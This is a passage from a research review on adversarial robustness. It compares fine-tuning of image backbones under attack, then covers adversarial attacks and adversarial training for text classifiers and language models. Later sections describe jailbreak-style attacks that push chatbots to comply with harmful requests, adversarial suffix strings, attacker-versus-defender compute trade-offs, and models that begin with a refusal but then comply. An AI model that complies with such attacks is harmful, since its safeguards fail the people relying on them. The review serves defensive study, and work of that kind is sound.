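$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le t_1\\ \varepsilon\,\dfrac{t-t_1}{t_2-t_1} & t_1<t<t_2\\ \varepsilon & t\ge t_2\end{cases}$$

The table shows results on the car dataset, with attacks at 4/255. CLIP pre-trains a network to match photographs with captions.

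| Backbone | Clean: fixed budget | Clean: gradual | Under attack: fixed budget | Under attack: gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 12.7 | 73.4 | 4.9 | 19.1 |
| Swin | 60.2 | 84.7 | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 69.6 | 88.9 | 43.2 | 57.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 70.0 | 2.9 | 19.3 |
| ViT, CLIP | 4.9 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 2.8 | 90.9 | 1.6 | 74.1 |

The CLIP ConvNeXt was the worst of the six models with a fixed budget and the best, by more than 15 points, with a gradual one. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained a transformer from random weights, a gradual budget added only 0.7 points of robust accuracy. It probably made a much larger difference for the CLIP ConvNeXt because that model had pretrained features to preserve.

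The gradual budget raised clean accuracy in all 30 pairings of backbone and dataset. Accuracy under attack rose in 21 pairings and fell in nine, including four of the six backbones on dog breeds. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer a metric that averages accuracy over every budget from zero to the target. This average improved in all 30 pairings, but it can rise even when accuracy at the full budget falls.

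### Forty backbones, two losses

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, published in August 2025 by a team with some of the same members, is a much broader benchmark of fine-tuning. It covers 40 backbones from 19 architectures, including hybrids that combine convolution with attention. The team fine-tuned each backbone on six small datasets (aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, varied objects and satellite images), using either standard adversarial training or TRADES, a loss that adds a penalty for differences between predictions on clean and attacked images.

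They did this under three protocols, training 1,440 models. Each training attack took ten steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then tested every model on clean images, common corruptions and attacks in three norms, for 7,200 measurements. The table shows the top-ranked model under each protocol, with its accuracy averaged over the six datasets and five tests.

| Protocol | Top-ranked backbone | Pre-training | Loss | Average accuracy |
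|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 50 epochs | ConvNeXt-B | Ordinary, ImageNet-22K | TRADES | 66.0 |
| All weights, 5 epochs | ConvNeXt-T | Adversarial, ImageNet | TRADES | 20.2 |
| New classifier only, 50 epochs | DeiT-S | Adversarial, ImageNet | Standard | 30.4 |

ImageNet-22K is the set that earlier sections call ImageNet-21K. The ranking counts how many other models each model beat in each test, so the top-ranked model doesn't always have the highest average accuracy. Another ConvNeXt-T averaged 25.8% with five epochs. The best 50-epoch score is about 2.6 times as high. The paper calls it 61% higher, when it is the five-epoch score that is 61% lower.

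Unlike Tang and colleagues, the researchers tuned the learning rates, weight decay and schedule separately for every combination. Each combination got 140 minutes of tuning on one graphics card, so large networks got fewer trials than small ones. All the models used AdamW, so the benchmark doesn't compare optimisers.

### Where TRADES helps

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES gave higher average accuracy than standard adversarial training for 34 of the 40 backbones. The next table, calculated from the published scores, compares the two results for each backbone. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over all datasets and tests.

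| Size (millions of weights) | Backbones | TRADES ahead | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5–10) | 7 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Medium (25–30) | 14 | 11 | 6.6 |
| Large (80–90) | 19 | 18 | 9.5 |

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that convolutional and hybrid networks benefit most from TRADES, while the two losses tie in attention-based networks. The paired results don't support a contrast between convolutional and attention-based networks. TRADES did better on 15 of the 18 attention-based backbones and 13 of the 16 convolutional ones, and the mean gain was about 7 points in both groups. All six hybrids did better with TRADES, by 15 points on average. Among convolutional networks, TRADES helped all 11 ConvNeXts but only two of the other five.

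Part of TRADES' lead may come from clean accuracy. Two of the five tests use clean or corrupted images, and results on these two were closely correlated. The researchers also set the penalty weight to β = 1, well below the common setting of 6, so the loss emphasized clean images much more than TRADES usually does.

The delay that Ngnawé and colleagues found suggests why TRADES helps here. Standard adversarial training used attacked images at full strength from the first epoch, but TRADES always includes a loss on the clean image. A new classifier also gives similar probabilities for every image, so the disagreement penalty starts close to zero. The network can therefore learn the task before the penalty becomes important. Comparing TRADES with standard adversarial training in which the attack strength increases gradually would test this explanation.

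### Convolution or attention?

A convolutional network had the best overall result on each of the six datasets, but the six convolutional models in the top ten were all ConvNeXt-Bs. A ResNet-50 with ordinary pretraining came 64th or 65th out of 80, depending on the loss. Two hybrid models came second and third, and the best purely attention-based model came sixth.

The backbones also differed in their pre-training, so a fairer comparison pairs backbones of similar size that were pre-trained on the same data. The table gives average accuracy after 50 epochs of training with TRADES.

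| Pre-training data | Convolutional network | Accuracy | Transformer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | Swin-T | 33.3 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 | ViT-B | 41.7 |
| ImageNet-22K | ConvNeXt-B | 66.0 | ViT-B | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-22K, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 56.7 | Swin-B | 60.2 |
| Captioned photographs (CLIP) | ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 | ViT-B | 42.8 |

ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by a wide margin every time, but Swin-B was 3.5 points ahead of ConvNeXt-B, and also ahead with standard adversarial training. Convolution therefore isn't always best, even within this benchmark.

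Pre-training on ImageNet-22K instead of ImageNet raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 11 points and lowered ViT-B's by 11. With standard adversarial training, the changes were smaller but in the same directions. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, the larger dataset helped ViT-B/16 more than ResNet-50 on corrupted images. More pre-training data therefore does not reliably improve every architecture.

### Robust pre-training

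Robust pre-training, in which the backbone learns from attacked images, has its clearest advantage when fine-tuning is short or changes only the classifier. Robust backbones took the top four places in five-epoch fine-tuning and the top three when only the classifier was trainable. Fine-tuning can't make a frozen backbone more robust, so it makes sense to start with one that is already robust.

Five epochs was an extremely short run. With batches of about 1,000 images, it gave only 5 weight updates on the flower dataset, which has 1,020 training images, and about 35 on cars. The advantage of robust pre-training under this protocol may shrink quickly with more updates.

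After 50 epochs, the effect differed between architectures. The next table compares backbones pretrained on ImageNet with and without attacks.

| Architecture | TRADES: ordinary backbone | TRADES: robust backbone | Standard: ordinary backbone | Standard: robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 | 37.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 39.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 49.0 | 47.3 | 35.4 |
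| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 45.9 |
| ViT-B | 41.7 | 30.9 | 37.7 | 25.8 |

With both losses, robust pre-training helped DeiT-S and ResNet-50 but harmed ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B. The robust and ordinary backbones came from different projects, so other differences in their pre-training may have contributed to these results.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also concludes that robust pre-training may bring limited returns in larger architectures, but its benchmark doesn't show that returns diminish with size in general. Moving from medium to large backbones raised the average ranking score by 12% with robust pre-training and by 43% with ordinary supervised pre-training. However, only five backbones had robust pre-training, and the 12% is low mainly because ViT-B did worse than the smaller DeiT-S. Among ConvNeXt models pretrained on ImageNet alone, the score rose by 32% with robust pre-training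 and by 13% without it.

Another finding is that the fine-tuning loss should differ from the pre-training loss. On five of the six datasets, the best model with robust pre-training had switched losses. However, all five robust backbones were pre-trained with standard adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, and any benefit from switching can't be separated from TRADES' general advantage.

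The ranking is also a limited measure of robustness. Each score comes from one training run and at most 1,000 test images, which gives a margin of error of up to 3 points. The appendix describes rotating through the attacks from one image to the next. If that means each image faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the models would look more robust than they would under all four. The largest training set has 6,922 images and the largest backbone has about 90 million weights, so the ranking may not hold for bigger models or datasets.

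### Why results on images don't transfer directly to text

Image attacks can change a pixel slightly, but text attacks have to replace, insert or delete whole words or characters. Searching for the worst such change to every training example takes a lot of compute. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a common shortcut, which is to perturb the vectors that represent words inside the model. A slightly perturbed vector for "good" usually matches no word, so training a model to resist it may not help against real text.

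In their tests on film reviews, this kind of adversarial training raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, a transformer, under four text attacks by only 2 to 6 points. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.0% to 88.2%.

Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. Adding the single word "not" to "the film was good" reverses the verdict, while adding a whole sentence about the weather doesn't change it. Some researchers limit how much text the attacker may add, and others require the new text to have a similar meaning. Neither limit is equivalent to an image budget such as 4/255, so the same level of robustness may mean quite different things in different studies.

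Failure is harder to define for a chatbot than for a classifier, because a chatbot can give many acceptable answers rather than one correct label. Researchers often test whether an attacker can get the chatbot to comply with a harmful request, and use another language model to judge the answer. A model that refused every request would be very hard to attack, but it would also be useless. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, although it may still start to comply a few words later.

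The attack success rate also doesn't measure how difficult the attacks were. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), two versions of a model had similar rates, but the attacker needed noticeably more computation to reach the same level of risk with one than with the other.

### Adversarial training in language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest controlled comparison of model sizes. They adversarially trained language models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, and attacked them by adding a short string to the text.

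In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from clean text. Attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Like Tang and colleagues' AR, attack success counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

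Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% for the largest, but on spam it was higher for a model with 6.7 billion weights than for one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

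The robustness gained from training also carried over to some other attacks. Models of every size that were trained against a strong attack resisted a weaker one. When the attacker placed the adversarial string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. Training did not make models of any size reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

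Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. If the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker therefore had an advantage at every model size they studied, though this advantage shrank as models grew. They suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond their largest model.

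*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that find documents, rank them or score a chatbot's answers. Adversarial training made all three more robust to small word changes without necessarily making them less effective. But the usual methods didn't reliably help when the attacker inserted extra content.

None of these experiments measures how much helpfulness models lose through adversarial training. In Howe and colleagues' "Helpful" task, the model only judges which of two answers is more helpful. They also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests and found that the larger ones were more robust, but they did not adversarially train these models. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* cites three studies in which adversarial training made language models more resistant to such requests. There still seems to be no controlled comparison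 across several families of chatbots that measures the rate of unnecessary refusals in the same way for each.

There is also little evidence about architecture. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data and design details, but both are transformers that predict the next token, so agreement between them doesn't show that adversarial training would work equally well in a different kind of language model.

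### Label smoothing in text classifiers

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, trained BERT, a transformer for classifying text, with and without label smoothing. They used a smoothing strength of 0.45, which gives the correct class a target of 77.5% when there are two classes. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on correctly classified texts, without smoothing and then with it, so lower is better. The first two attacks replace words using only the model's outputs, and the third also uses its gradients.

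| Task | Word attack 1 | Word attack 2 | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Smoothing lowered every attack success rate in the table, but the strongest attack on each task still succeeded on at least 77% of texts. Gains were generally smaller when Yang and colleagues tested the models on a different dataset from the one used in training. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, became more vulnerable to the second word attack on film reviews, with the attack's success rate rising from 60.2% to 65.0%.

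The largest gains came against the gradient attack, which may be a sign of gradient masking. On restaurant reviews, the first word attack and the gradient attack had similar success rates against the ordinary model. After label smoothing, the word attack still succeeded on 92.9% of texts, while the gradient attack succeeded on only 36.2%. The attacks change text in different ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

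Raina and colleagues showed that a model's confidence can easily disrupt text attacks, including those that don't use gradients. They rescaled the scores of an ordinary DeBERTa model to make it extremely confident without changing any of its predicted labels. Its accuracy under one character-level attack rose from 20.1% to 65.6%, but fell back to 21.6% when the attacker corrected the scale before searching for attacks.

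Extremely low confidence in its predictions also made the model appear more robust. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 32.2%, but fell to 22.0% when the attacker optimised the scale. Label smoothing lowers confidence much less, so the experiment doesn't prove that the gains in BERT are false. But Yang and colleagues don't seem to have tried an attack that corrects the scale, which would be an easy test.

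Raina and colleagues did find a gain that remained after this correction. They divided the scores by 200 during training, which leads the model to make its raw scores differ more, whereas label smoothing brings them closer together. Accuracy under the character-level attack rose from 21.1% to 35.2% after correction, and clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. There was also a gain with several forms of adversarial training, but not against an attack the model had already trained on.

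BERT, ALBERT and DeBERTa are all transformers, and so is DistilBERT, the compressed version of BERT that Yang and colleagues also tested. These studies therefore can't show whether label smoothing affects convolutional text classifiers in the same way. They also don't show whether it makes a chatbot harder to manipulate, since a chatbot produces a sequence of words instead of one label.
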